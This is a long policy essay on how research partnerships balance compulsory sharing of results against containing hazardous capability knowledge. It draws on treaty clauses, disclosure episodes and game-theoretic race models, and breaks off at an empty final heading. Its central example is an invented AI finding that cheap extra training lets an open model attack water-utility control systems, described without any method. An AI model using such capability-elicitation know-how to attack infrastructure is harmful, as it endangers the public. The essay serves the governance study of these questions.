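# Compulsory sharing of research breakthroughs and the containment of dangerous knowledge

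## What must be disclosed, to whom, and what is being contained?

Research partnerships between companies, universities or states often oblige their members to share what they discover. Security rules oblige some of the same people to stop dangerous discoveries from spreading. These discoveries are hazardous capability knowledge, meaning findings or methods that would let more people cause serious harm. Containment means limiting who learns such a finding or delaying when they learn it. Biologists, exporters and inventors have all faced versions of both duties. The same problem now arises in artificial intelligence (AI), where several proposals would have states or companies develop advanced systems in a joint laboratory.

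In a hypothetical AI research consortium of ten organisations, the charter requires each member to send all significant results to all the others within 30 days. An engineer at one member, the finder, discovers that a few thousand dollars of extra training turns an ordinary model into one that can break into the control systems of water utilities. The method works on models that anyone can download. *Towards Responsible Governing AI Proliferation* (2024) calls this sort of information "capability keys", because it draws unexpected abilities out of a model without much more computing power. The result is plainly significant, so the charter requires the finder to send it to the other nine members within 30 days.

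### Three audiences

The finder could report to an authority (a government or the consortium's own governing body), share with the other nine members, or publish for anyone to read. The charter in the example requires only sharing among members, and nobody in the case has a duty to inform the public. If a statute in the finder's country also required developers to report dangerous capabilities, that would be a separate duty with its own recipient and deadline. The finder could fulfil it without telling its nine partners, and if it wrote to all nine on day 29, it would still have told no government.

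The three are easy to confuse because publication satisfies every duty at once. A paper on the open web reaches the ministry, the partners and anyone who might misuse it at the same time. That is convenient in ordinary science, but for hazardous capability knowledge, publication is the one route that makes containment impossible, and a duty to share among members does not require it. However, if the charter does not bind recipients to confidentiality, any of the nine may publish what the finder sent.

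Some companies already treat disclosure to the government and disclosure to the public separately. In 2026, unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses in some of the mathematics behind online encryption. The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government (ABC News, *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses in some ways data is protected*, 2026) but declined to publish their methods (Constantin, *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*, 2026).

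An authority that receives a disclosure can also pass it on. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) proposes a government coordinator that would receive reports of dangerous AI capabilities and pass the noteworthy ones to "defenders", the agencies and companies able to act on them, as long as possible before the public hears. In the invented case, the water utilities would be the obvious defenders, but they are not members of the consortium, so they would not be informed even if every member complied fully with the charter. Some results can also be shared with only some partners. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) raised the possibility of sharing certain results only within a predetermined set of organisations that meet criteria such as effective information security.

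### Five levels of detail

A laboratory chooses what to release as well as to whom and when, so decisions about disclosure are not "all or nothing", as *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, by Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues, puts it. The finder has at least five things it can disclose separately, and an episode at Google shows how far a real organisation can separate them.

In March 2026 Google's quantum computing group announced that a future quantum computer could break the cryptography behind most cryptocurrencies with far fewer resources than experts had thought. *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* (Babbush and Neven, 2026) describes how the group consulted the US government, published its resource estimates with advice on defence, and withheld the quantum circuits. In place of the circuits, the group released a zero-knowledge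 proof, which lets an outsider verify that somebody has a solution without seeing it.

| What can be disclosed | In the invented case | In Google's case |
|---|---|---|
| That a result exists | The finder holds a restricted result about cyberattack | Public |
| What it does | Cheap training lets an ordinary model break into water utilities | Public, with cost estimates |
| How to defend against it | What utilities should repair and what AI developers should watch for | Public: move to cryptography that resists quantum computers |
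| The method | The training recipe | Withheld |
| The artefact | Code, data and the altered model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) | Withheld, with a proof of existence instead |

The lower rows are more dangerous because they require less of the recipient. Someone with the altered weights needs only a computer to run them. Someone with the recipe needs data, money and some competence, while someone who knows only what the result does must still work out the recipe.

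If researchers withhold their method, nobody else can check their claim. Google's proof was meant to let others check its claim without seeing the method, but the attempt partly failed. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) recounts how, within about two weeks, the security firm produced a "better" proof by exploiting faults in the software that generated Google's. Google repaired the software, and its scientific claims stood.

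Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, applies the same idea to AI safety research, with four levels of access. A result may be public, public with the dangerous parts removed, open only to vetted third parties, or delayed until the risk falls. Navaie compares this to a drug company that publishes its trial protocols and adverse-event data but keeps the synthesis route secret. A public log records that a restriction exists, what categories of material it covers, who signed it and when they will review it, so outsiders can contest the restriction without seeing the content.

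### Information hazards and dual use

The usual vocabulary for this kind of danger comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defines an information hazard as a risk arising from the spread, or potential spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The definition excludes lies and errors. Three of Bostrom's subtypes fit the table closely. A data hazard comes from specific data, such as a pathogen's genetic sequence or, here, the altered weights. An idea hazard comes from a general idea that a capable developer can fill in without further help. An attention hazard arises when someone points to a potent possibility, even one already in the open literature, and so saves an adversary from having to search for it among many alternatives.

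Attention hazards make the third row of the table riskier than it looks. Bostrom observes that the better defenders concentrate on their worst weakness, the more useful their conclusions may be to an attacker. If every water utility receives an urgent notice to replace one particular component, an attacker who sees the notice could infer that the component is vulnerable.

"Dual use" is an older term with more than one meaning. In US federal regulations it describes items with both commercial and military or proliferation applications. Elsewhere it describes any technology that people can use for good or harm, which is the sense Wasil and colleagues adopt. The finder's method probably meets both definitions, since a utility could use it to test its own systems and an army could use it to attack someone else's. A method for defrauding pensioners at scale would meet only the broader one. Many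 of the experts interviewed for *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* independently complained that existing definitions were too vague. The proposal warns that this vagueness will lead companies to send the authority too many reports if they fear liability and too few if they are unsure of legal protection. A charter that relies on the word "significant" risks the same problems.

### How bare knowledge helps an imitator

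Revealing only that a result exists, the top row of the table, is often harmful. A rival deciding whether to search for a method has to estimate the chance *e* that any such method exists and the chance *f* of finding it if it does. If success is worth *V* and the search costs *C*, the search is worthwhile when *e* × *f* × *V* is greater than *C*. Suppose *f* is one half and *V* is twenty times *C*. A rival who puts *e* at 5% expects to recover half the cost, and so doesn't search. Once the rival hears that somebody has succeeded, *e* rises to 1 and the expected return rises to ten times the cost, even though the rival has learned nothing about how to do it.

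Gidney (2026), in *The French have the Quantum Circuits*, makes the point from experience, having found the method that Google withheld. He recalls George Dantzig, who solved two open problems in statistics because he mistook them for homework. He adds that a conspicuous secret attracts more people to the problem, perhaps a hundred times as many in a field as small as quantum computing, and that thugs can learn from it whom to threaten.

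Google's secret lasted two months. By June, *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (Schrottenloher, 2026) had openly described a design with similar resource requirements. This was not a clean test of whether others can reproduce a design just from knowing that it exists, because Google had also published an exact target, and Gidney concedes that the key ideas were in the group's earlier papers, where anyone could have combined them.

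A rumour seems to have been enough to start an even faster effort in mathematics. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's researchers heard that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous questions with a million dollars on each, and set a new internal model to work on all the open ones. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's account, in which the agents settled one of them, a question about the equations of fluid flow, about 88 hours after launch. *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (Axios, 2026) reports that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, who had been working on closely related problems with an Anthropic researcher, questioned whether OpenAI had rushed to pursue a direction it learned of from their work. OpenAI denied having seen that work, but could not rule out that de-identified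 data from the pair's use of its products had helped to improve its models. The episode still shows the effect on *e*, because a rumour prompted the company to spend millions of dollars on a search.

The effect on *f* is a separate question. The security company Semgrep asked five AI models to find two software flaws whose existence was already public. *Needles and haystacks* (Semgrep, 2026) reports that none succeeded without "extremely revealing hints". Semgrep tested the models available in April 2026, and stronger ones have appeared since. The result is therefore evidence that knowing only that a flaw exists can be too little to find it, but weaker evidence that this will remain true.

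The finder's wording matters even in a short notice. Telling nine well-equipped laboratories that cheap extra training produces this particular skill would settle their doubts and narrow their search. Telling them only that a restricted result on cyberattack exists would reveal much less, but it would also leave them much less able to judge whether the restriction was made in good faith.

### The case for sharing and the case for containment

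Those who favour sharing can argue that a utility could use the method to find its own weak points before an intruder does, and that ten laboratories would make this possible sooner than one. Openness also exposes mistakes, as Google learned when outsiders tested its proof. Defenders need warning too, and Gidney had published earlier results of the same kind because people cannot plan a defence without knowing what an attack would require. If the finder alone keeps the method, one member in ten can break into water systems everywhere, and the others must trust it not to. Bostrom, who generally favours caution, notes that restrictions on information have often served special interests, and a consortium member that wants to protect a commercial lead may be tempted to call its result dangerous. Secrecy may be futile in any case. *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Lang, 2026) reproduces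 an exchange among open-source security specialists in which one is "sorely tempted" to assume that others can trivially find any flaw that a language model helped to find, and to give up on embargoes altogether.

The argument for containment is that it allows time to prepare and limits the number of organisations that could leak or misuse a finding. A laboratory can disclose a finding later but cannot take it back once disclosed, and Wasil and colleagues think this asymmetry should weigh heavily when the consequences are uncertain. The delay is useful if somebody uses it. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic limited its Mythos model to a small group of major technology companies in April 2026 in the hope that defenders could strengthen their systems first. Limiting the number of holders also reduces the risk of a leak. If every organisation holding the finder's method has a 2% chance of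 leaking it in a given year, the risk is 2% with one holder and about 18% with ten, assuming they leak independently. Deliberate misuse follows a similar logic, known as the unilateralist's curse, in which the least cautious party determines the outcome for everybody because each can act alone.

Much of the disagreement is about how long the utilities need to repair their systems and how long the secret would last. If repair takes a month and rediscovery a year, containment is clearly justified, but if those figures are reversed, it mostly withholds the information from honest members.

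### When the duties conflict

Many apparent conflicts disappear once the audience and level of detail for each duty are clear. A statute that requires a report to the government does not contradict a charter that requires sharing with partners. If "results" in the charter means what a discovery does, not how to reproduce it, the finder can describe the danger and the defence by day 30 and withhold the instructions. If the utilities can finish their repairs in three weeks, the finder can wait for them and still share everything on time. If disclosure would harm only the finder's market position, there is no duty of containment to weigh against the charter. Bostrom separately labels information that merely strengthens a rival a "competitiveness hazard".

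This sorting does not resolve every conflict. The charter may expressly require enough detail for the other members to reproduce the result, when that detail is what makes it dangerous. Members may be unable to recognise an intrusion without knowing how the intruder's model works, so the information they need for defence could also be used to attack. The valuable secret may be that the method exists, in which case even a redacted notice reveals it. Or a government may forbid the finder to tell a foreign partner what the charter requires it to tell all nine members.

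Timing can also create a conflict. Suppose the utilities need a year to replace their equipment, the charter covers methods, and one of the nine members is known for poor security. Sharing in full on day 30 gives that member the method eleven months before the utilities finish the replacement. Withholding it breaks the charter, and the other eight members, who may have done nothing to deserve suspicion, cannot tell whether the finder is being cautious or self-interested.

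## Why do research partnerships require members to share what they find?

The invented charter is stricter than most real ones because it sets a fixed 30-day deadline and covers all significant results. Four international organisations and one large funding programme all require somebody to disclose results, but they differ over who must disclose and to whom, and only some have provisions for dangerous results. CERN operates particle accelerators near Geneva. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) promotes civil nuclear technology and checks that nobody diverts it to weapons. ITER is building an experimental fusion reactor in the south of France. Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, has overseen civil nuclear work in its member states since 1958. Horizon Europe is the European Union's main research grant programme.

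### What sharing is for

Partners pool money because a fusion reactor costs more than any of them wants to pay alone, and a partner that cannot use the results has made a bad bargain. The seven parties to the *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2006) therefore promised in its preamble to share the scientific and technological benefits equally for use in fusion research. Similarly, Euratom's members agreed that any member state or company has a right to a licence for a patent the Community owns if it can make effective use of the invention.

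A duty to share also prevents free-riding. Suppose each of ten members spends 10 million on research and finds something worth 4 million to every member that has it. If all ten share, each gets 40 million of value for the 10 million it spent. A member that keeps its own result secret still gets the same 40 million, and may gain a commercial lead worth, say, another 3 million. Every member has this incentive, but if all ten keep their results secret, each gets only 7 million for the 10 million it spent, so none of them should have joined.

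States also care about equality for its own sake, since few governments will pay to train a rival. The IAEA's founders based the agency on the sovereign equality of its members, and ITER's parties must apply their information rules equally to everyone. Sharing also helps partners catch mistakes. ITER's suppliers must let the organisation use even confidential know-how when regulators require it for safety or quality control.

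These purposes call for different amounts of disclosure. A partner that wants a return on its money needs enough detail to use the result, and treating partners equally means giving every other partner the same detail. Checking for errors requires only a few competent people with access to the method. To deter free-riding, it may be enough for each member to deposit its results with a body that can confirm it has them. A consortium could therefore keep a dangerous method from most of its members while still checking it for errors and discouraging hoarding. Those members would, however, lose some of what they paid for.

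### What the clauses compel

CERN has the broadest duty to share its results. The *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (CERN, 1953) requires the organisation to publish its experimental and theoretical results "or otherwise" make them generally available, and states that it "shall have no concern with work for military requirements". The clause sets no deadline and makes no exception for dangerous results. The founders could accept this because they confined CERN to fundamental research, where they expected few such results. They gave member states more latitude: a state must help the exchange of technical information, but it may withhold anything in its possession if the state itself judges that sharing it would be contrary to its security interests.

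Under *The Statute of the IAEA*, which opened for signature in 1956, each member "should" provide whatever information it judges helpful to the agency. If the agency helps with a member's research project, for example by supplying nuclear material or equipment, the member "shall" hand over all scientific information developed as a result of that help. A state that never asks for help does not have this stronger duty. The agency must then assemble the information it receives and make it available in an accessible form. The article on information has no deadline and no security exception. Its drafters relied instead on each state's promise, at the start of a project, not to use the help for any military purpose.

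ITER's partners include China, Russia and the United States, and their agreement is much more detailed. It divides intellectual property into "generated" property, which a member produces in carrying out the agreement, and "background" property, which it produced earlier or outside the agreement's scope. A member that produces generated property must notify all the others "in a timely manner" and provide details. It must also give them an irrevocable, royalty-free licence for publicly sponsored fusion research, and offer them a licence for commercial fusion on terms no worse than outsiders get.

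Background intellectual property stays with its owner, but a member that builds it into an ITER component must license much of it. Confidential know-how gets more protection. The ITER organisation may use it to build, run and repair the reactor, under a confidentiality arrangement. For the other members' own research programmes, the owner only has to make its best efforts to license the know-how commercially or sell them the finished item. A partner can therefore obtain a component without learning how to make it. The same compromise would fail for a hazardous AI model, because its weights can be used without the training recipe.

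The agreement also has a security exception, under which no member has to transfer material, equipment or technology if doing so would break national export control law. Each member can therefore narrow its duty to share by tightening its own export controls, without asking the other six.

Horizon Europe works through contracts with universities and companies. Partners in a funded project must give one another free access to the results they need for their own tasks, and access on fair and reasonable conditions to the results they need to exploit their own. They must also publish their results as soon as feasible, subject to intellectual property, security rules and other legitimate interests. A partner that plans to publish must warn the others, who can object if publication would significantly harm them. Classification overrides these rules, so a partner may not disclose classified information,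 even to another participant in the same project, without written approval from the funding authority.

| | What triggers the duty | Who receives the information | When | Exception for security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CERN | The organisation's own results | Anyone | No deadline | None for the organisation; member states decide for themselves what to withhold |
| IAEA | Information developed with the agency's help | The agency, which then makes it available | No deadline | None in the article |
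| ITER | Property generated under the agreement | All members and the organisation | "In a timely manner" | National export control law |
| Horizon Europe | Results of the funded project | Partners that need them, then the public | Publication as soon as feasible | Security rules and classification |
| Euratom | A nuclear patent application | The Commission, and other governments if the state asks for a security grading | 3 to 18 months after filing | A grading restricts handling and onward release |

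None of these texts sets a fixed deadline as short as 30 days. Only the Euratom Treaty states its deadlines in months, and the same chapter of that treaty covers both the duty to share knowledge and the duty to contain it.

### One patent application under Euratom

Suppose a Belgian company invents a better way to reprocess spent nuclear fuel and applies for a patent in Brussels on 1 January. Reprocessing can also yield material for weapons, so the invention interests both power companies and defence ministries. Articles 12 to 29 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* (2016) set out what happens next.

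Because the subject is specifically nuclear, Belgium must ask the company to let it send the contents to the European Commission. If the company agrees, Belgium has until 1 April to send them. If the company refuses, Belgium must still tell the Commission by the same date that the application exists. The Commission then has two months to request the contents. If it does, Belgium asks the company again. Even if the company refuses a second time, Belgium must send the contents within 18 months of filing, by 1 July of the following year, unless the Commission has extended its own deadline for requesting them.

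For an invention that is not specifically nuclear but is essential to nuclear energy, a member state has 18 months to report that a patent application exists, and then two months to send its contents if asked. Neither duty applies if an agreement with a non-member country or an international organisation forbids the communication. A member can therefore withhold from its partners whatever it has agreed with an outside ally to keep secret.

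At this point the Commission has the application but must keep it confidential and may use it only for documentation. Anyone else who wants to use the invention needs the company's consent or a compulsory licence.

A rival firm that wants a compulsory licence must show that it could use the invention effectively, that the owner is not meeting the nuclear development needs of the country concerned, and that the owner has ignored a request to meet them. For inventions that are not specifically nuclear, four years must also have passed since filing. The owner can defeat the claim with a legitimate reason, such as not having had enough time, and receives full compensation if it loses. The Community and its joint undertakings can get a licence more easily when they need an invention to continue their own research.

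Even then, the Commission cannot grant the licence itself, and the procedure the treaty sets makes use much harder to compel than disclosure. The Commission notifies the owner, who has one month to propose taking the dispute to an Arbitration Committee. If the Commission or the rival firm refuses arbitration, the Commission cannot ask the state to impose a licence. If the owner proposes nothing, the Commission may ask Belgium to grant the licence. If Belgium refuses or stays silent for four months, the Commission has two months to go to the Court of Justice.

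Belgium may also think that the invention could harm its defence interests, in which case it tells the Commission which security grading the application needs and for how long. The Commission must still pass the communication to the other member states, who perhaps need it to guard equivalent applications in their own patent offices, and all of them must protect it at the level Belgium has chosen. However, the Commission needs Belgium's consent to pass the application to a joint undertaking or, through a member state, to a company. Belgium may refuse only for defence reasons.

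In return, Belgium must let the inventor file corresponding applications in other member states and must compensate the inventor, under national law, for damage that the classification causes. If communicating the invention to the Commission leads to a leak or misuse, the Community must make good the damage. This rule is unusual among the texts compared here because it makes the party that compelled the disclosure pay for a breach.

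Results from the Community's own research follow a different procedure. If the Commission thinks that disclosure could harm a member's defence interests, it applies a provisional grading and immediately informs all the governments. They have three months to reply, after which the highest grading that any of them requested applies. Only a unanimous Council can lower it. Secrecy therefore becomes more likely as membership grows. If each government independently had a 5% chance of demanding the strictest grading, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 26% with the six founding members and about 75% with 27. A graded result can still reach companies through their governments, and each state keeps its right to require a licence on a Community patent for its own needs.

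### How much members have used the machinery

The compulsory notices worked from the beginning. Euratom's *Documentation attached to Eighth General Report on the Activities of the Community* (1965) records that the Commission had received details of 11,322 patent applications by the end of 1964, an average of about 1,600 a year over the treaty's first seven years. It received 1,361 of them in 1964, and the report notes that states had met the time limits.

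Few companies applied for licences on the Community's own patents. In 1964 the Commission granted only one new licence, for an instrument that measures density, and four more were under negotiation. This was partly because companies had not yet decided to build the prototype reactors that would need the larger inventions. The Commission also blamed the treaty, which rules out exclusive licences. This made the patents less attractive, because a company that had to spend heavily to bring an invention to market could not stop a competitor from licensing the same patent.

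To prepare for disputes, the Council adopted rules of procedure for the Arbitration Committee in *Regulation No 7/63/Euratom* (EUR-Lex, 1963). The Commission's account of its patent work for 1964 mentions no compulsory licence and no security grading. This suggests that compulsory licences were at least rare, but it is weaker evidence about gradings, since a public report might well leave them out.

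The treaty has since been mostly neglected. The legal scholar Trüe observes that it has largely kept its 1957 form and that lawyers regard quite a few of its provisions as outdated or obsolete. In 2002 a Commission working party proposed dropping the whole chapter on information. According to BBH (2018), a law firm that studied how to reform the treaty, the working party thought the chapter duplicated other European law. It criticized other provisions, such as those on the ownership of nuclear material, but not this chapter, for having "never been applied". The reform failed and the articles remain in force. BBH would move most of them into ordinary EU law, but suggests that the security provisions could stay alongside stronger rules against nuclear proliferation.

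Euratom is therefore good evidence that states will routinely report inventions to a common authority when a public act triggers the duty to report and the deadline is fixed. It is much weaker evidence that they will share sensitive inventions, because nobody has published a count of the security gradings or of the inventions that never reached a patent office.

### How members avoid sharing

There can be lawful ways to avoid sharing a discovery. A company that keeps its invention as a trade secret files no patent application, so the Euratom duty does not apply. An IAEA member can keep its most valuable work out of the projects for which it seeks help. ITER's rules count know-how as intellectual property only if somebody has documented it, so an undocumented technique may fall outside the duty to share.

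Late reporting is harder to police when the rule sets no deadline. An ITER member that takes a year to notify its partners can argue that a year was "timely", and by then it may have a product. Fusion for Energy, the EU body that manages Europe's contribution to ITER, has stricter contracts. According to the slides for its *Intellectual Property and Information Issues* (2010), contractors must sign a declaration of new results with every deliverable and another at the end of the agreement. A contractor that wants to delay reporting a result must therefore sign an incomplete declaration, which is riskier than saying nothing.

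Members can also relabel a new result as background property. ITER's rules give them a strong incentive to do so, because the other members get a free research licence to a generated invention but may get only a commercial offer for confidential background know-how. The definition of background makes this easier, because it includes work done "outside of the scope" of the agreement, however recent. A laboratory with a private project on the same subject can assign a good idea to whichever project suits it. ITER (2013) therefore stresses two separate obligations, to identify the background property that members and contractors use and to declare what they generate. Fusion for Energy also writes ITER's access rules into its model contract, so that a member cannot escape them by giving the work to a supplier. A member also cannot keep a discovery to itself by resigning, because licences and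 duties under ITER's annex survive withdrawal.

These checks would work less well for the finder in the invented consortium. Its discovery took so little computing that it could be made on the finder's own computers over a weekend, and a list of the finder's background property from the day it joined would not show where the idea came from. Computing logs might help, if the charter let somebody inspect them.

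Security exceptions also let members avoid sharing. A CERN member state can withhold information if it considers that disclosure would harm its security, and the Euratom articles appoint nobody to check that a state's defence reasons are real. Yet an honest member with a dangerous result may need such an exception. If the charter has none, the member's lawful options may be the same ones that evaders use: delay, relabelling or leaving the method unwritten. A charter that closes every loophole without adding an open procedure for dangerous results would leave an honest finder worse off than a dishonest one.

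### Sharing without a duty

AI companies share safety information voluntarily, mainly through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. In 2025 its members signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in advanced AI. In 2026 some of them used the forum to try to stop other developers from copying their models by distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

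Companies have good reason to share information about copying voluntarily. Describing a suspicious pattern of use gives away little of commercial value, and the same copier may be targeting their competitors. In the earlier arithmetic, the private gain of 3 million from keeping quiet shrinks to nothing or becomes a loss, so nobody needs to compel members to share. But a member that discovers a new way to draw a powerful ability out of a model may want to protect its lead, and may also have good reason to fear what the recipients would do with the method. Cooperation against copying is therefore poor evidence that a member would volunteer such a method, or even tell the others that it exists.

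## Does compulsory sharing make a technology race safer or more dangerous?

ITER's partners all want the same reactor to work, but AI developers are also competing with one another, so a duty to share affects how fast and how carefully each one works. Formal models of such races give conflicting answers, partly because they cover different kinds of disclosure. A leader can tell its rivals how far ahead it is or how it got there. The invented consortium's charter compels both.

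### Sharing in return for restraint

Stafford and Trager (2022), in the draft *The IAEA Solution*, model the sharing of methods as a bargain between two states, one of which leads the other by some number of discoveries. In each period, both states decide whether to fund research, which may produce a discovery and may cause an accident that harms both. The leader then decides how much of its extra knowledge to share. Each discovery brings a steady benefit, which the states split if both have the discovery and the leader keeps if only the leader has it. Any discovery might also be the "transformative" one that ends the race, after which the winner gains and the loser suffers permanently.

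Under the bargain, the laggard stops its research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it hands over an older one, so the gap stays the same. The leader keeps the final discovery for itself. If either side breaks the deal, both stop cooperating for good, which usually means a race. The laggard gets a growing stock of technology without doing the research, and the leader is sure to win. Both also suffer fewer accidents, because only one of them is experimenting.

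A laggard close behind will refuse these terms because it has a good chance of winning, and a leader far ahead will stop sharing because it expects to win anyway. In one of the draft's worked cases, the laggard breaks the deal at a gap of one discovery, both keep it at two, and the leader breaks it at three or more. Stafford and Trager call this the "Goldilocks effect". It arises when ordinary discoveries are so valuable that even a laggard with no hope of winning would keep researching. When they are worth less, any large enough gap prevents a race, because the laggard gives up or because the leader keeps sharing to avoid the laggard's accidents. A larger penalty for losing can help preserve the deal. If that penalty falls from 4 to 1 in the same worked case, the leader has less to fear from a race and breaks the deal at every gap.

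Paying the laggard to stay out of the race sometimes works less well than sharing technology with it. If the leader pays cash, the gap grows until the leader no longer needs to pay. The laggard can foresee this and will start racing before then. The leader can foresee that too, so they never make the deal. Sharing technology keeps the laggard close enough to threaten to rejoin the race.

The threat can sometimes sustain the deal without inspectors. A laggard that researches secretly cannot openly use what it finds, and an accident would expose the research. If the decisive discovery is probably far off, or accidents are frequent or damaging, cheating may not be worthwhile. When the laggard cannot see what the leader discovers, the leader can promise to share one discovery every few periods, and the laggard only has to check that it arrives. This arrangement can fail through bad luck, because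 a leader that goes a long time without a discovery may have nothing left to share. Stafford and Trager removed monitoring from one side at a time, so they did not test a deal in which neither side can check the other.

Stafford and Trager's historical example is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which promised access to civil nuclear technology to states that renounced nuclear weapons. Several countries that US intelligence thought could build a bomb within a decade had insisted on this promise. They cite studies in which states that received civil nuclear help were more likely to seek weapons, although one of these studies also found that joining the treaty made a weapons programme less likely. *Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technology* describes a "robust debate" over whether the whole arrangement has done more harm than good.

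### How the gap changes the effect of sharing

The same sharing rule can have opposite effects. In a simple example, a rival can spend 15 on its own programme to compete for a prize worth 100. The rival's chance of winning depends on how many steps behind it is.

| Steps behind | Chance of winning | Expected gain from its own programme |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 35 |
| 2 | 40% | 25 |
| 3 | 25% | 10 |
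| 4 | 20% | 5 |
| 5 | 10% | −5 |

The sharing rule immediately moves the rival one step closer. The rival also receives further deliveries worth 12, which stop if it runs its own programme. A rival four steps behind would race without the rule, for an expected gain of 5. The rule puts it three steps behind, where it could gain 10 by racing or 12 by waiting, so it waits. A rival two steps behind races either way, but the rule moves it to one step behind, where racing is worth 35, and raises its chance of winning from 40% to 50%.

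The terms of sharing matter as much as the size of the gap. If deliveries continue whether or not the rival races, it has no reason to wait. A rival five steps behind, which would otherwise have stayed out, moves to four steps behind and starts a programme. If the leader sends only old results, a rival three steps behind stays there and prefers the 12 from waiting to the 10 from racing. New results would have moved it forward a step immediately and tempted it to race. The invented charter has the worse version of both terms, because members must share new results within 30 days and nobody gives up any research in return.

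A laggard that catches up can become a second source of danger. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) find that when rivals are moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard uses a risky technology only if it catches up with the leader.

### Telling rivals where they stand

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between zero and a maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety level wins, and the probability that its AI works without disaster equals its safety level. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between them.

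If every team knows the others' capabilities, the leader sets its safety level at its lead divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1, because the second team then gains nothing by cutting corners to overtake. When a rival's success is as bad as a disaster (*e* = 1), a lead of 0.6 produces a safety level of 0.6 and a 40% chance of disaster.

More knowledge can make this race more dangerous. For two fully hostile teams with a maximum capability of 2, the formulas give no risk of disaster if neither team knows even its own capability, a 33% risk if each knows only its own, and a risk of about 42% if both know everything. Only weak teams take large risks when knowledge is private, and a weak team wins only if the other is weak too, whereas public knowledge leads even two strong teams to take large risks if their capabilities are close. But if enmity and maximum capability are both 0.5, public knowledge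 is safer than private, with a risk of 67% instead of 78%.

Revealing a method has a different effect because it changes the gap itself. If the leader gives away enough to halve a lead of 0.6, its safety level falls to 0.3 and the chance of disaster rises from 40% to 70%. But Armstrong and colleagues suggest that sharing technology could also build trust. If sharing halved enmity too, the safety level would return to 0.6. Their model does not determine whether trust would grow that quickly.

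It also assumes that the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty Information and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) relaxes this assumption for two states by adding luck. A state's chance of winning is 1/(1 + exp(−*m* × *lead*)), where *lead* is the difference in scores and *m* measures how decisive a small advantage is. A lead of 0.5 gives a 62% chance of winning when *m* is 1 and a 95% chance when *m* is 6. For the plotted values, public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge when *m* is below 6 and more dangerous when it is above. When *m* is low, cutting corners barely improves a state's odds, even against a close rival, but when *m* is high it can determine who wins.

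Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both effects with cases from the Cold War. Soviet boasts about missile production helped persuade the United States that it was far behind, so it built missiles quickly. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's four, so accurate information might have slowed the race. The launch of Sputnik, by contrast, revealed a close rival's real progress and made the US satellite programme more urgent. They cite South Africa's secret nuclear programme as a case where concealment avoided a race, though secrecy also helped South Africa build six nuclear weapons. None of these cases tests how sharing information affects a race.

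Knowledge of a rival's progress is more useful when competitors can respond to each other over time. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that continually choose how fast to develop. Each profits from its own capability and loses from its rival's. If the more advanced firm moves ahead of a safety threshold, which rises at a fixed speed, a disaster could end both firms' profits. The firms can agree to keep pace with the threshold, each threatening to race if the other pulls ahead.

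This threat cannot sustain restraint if the risk of disaster is low. If the risk is high enough, restraint can last however long it takes to detect cheating. At risk levels in between, restraint lasts only if rivals can see hidden progress soon enough. For example, if the safety threshold rises at half the firms' top speed and new models stay hidden for six months, a firm that cheats can build a lead worth three months of full-speed work before its rival reacts. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators working inside companies could shorten the delay. They could report how capable a model is without passing on its training recipe.

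The teams in *Racing to the Precipice* choose only once, so they cannot use information to enforce an agreement. This largely explains why the two models give different results on transparency. Companies have not yet promised the kind of transparency that Fudenberg and Koh recommend. Six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026, but the accord does not require them to publish the results of their safety audits (Gan, 2026, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*).

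### Publishing every method at once

Gan also models the most extreme form of sharing. Several laboratories choose how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. Working faster improves a laboratory's chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any laboratory destroys the value of them all.

In Gan's illustration with three laboratories, each accepts another month of delay only if it reduces the cumulative hazard by at least 0.083. Of this threshold, 0.075 comes from competition for the prize, 0.005 from each laboratory ignoring the danger it creates for the others, and 0.0025 from ordinary impatience. If all three publish every capability finding immediately, only the impatience remains, because no laboratory can get ahead and each one's research advances the single frontier they all share. The time AI takes to go from automating machine-learning engineering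 to surpassing human experts in every field then rises from 18 months to 69, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 6%.

The 75% is an assumption taken from a scenario. If the probability starts at 25% instead, it falls to about 4%, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size. Publication must also be complete and immediate, because a laboratory that publishes late gets a head start and one that keeps some research private has a reason to race again. Foreign rivals can also read whatever the laboratories publish.

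Gan's model has a more serious limitation for hazardous capability knowledge, because it leaves out the misuse of published research by outsiders. The catastrophe in the model comes from a developer losing control of its own AI, so a published method for breaking into water utilities would do no harm in it, however many people read it. The result supports openness as a way of slowing a race, but offers little guidance on whether to publish a dangerous method.

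### Where the assumptions fail

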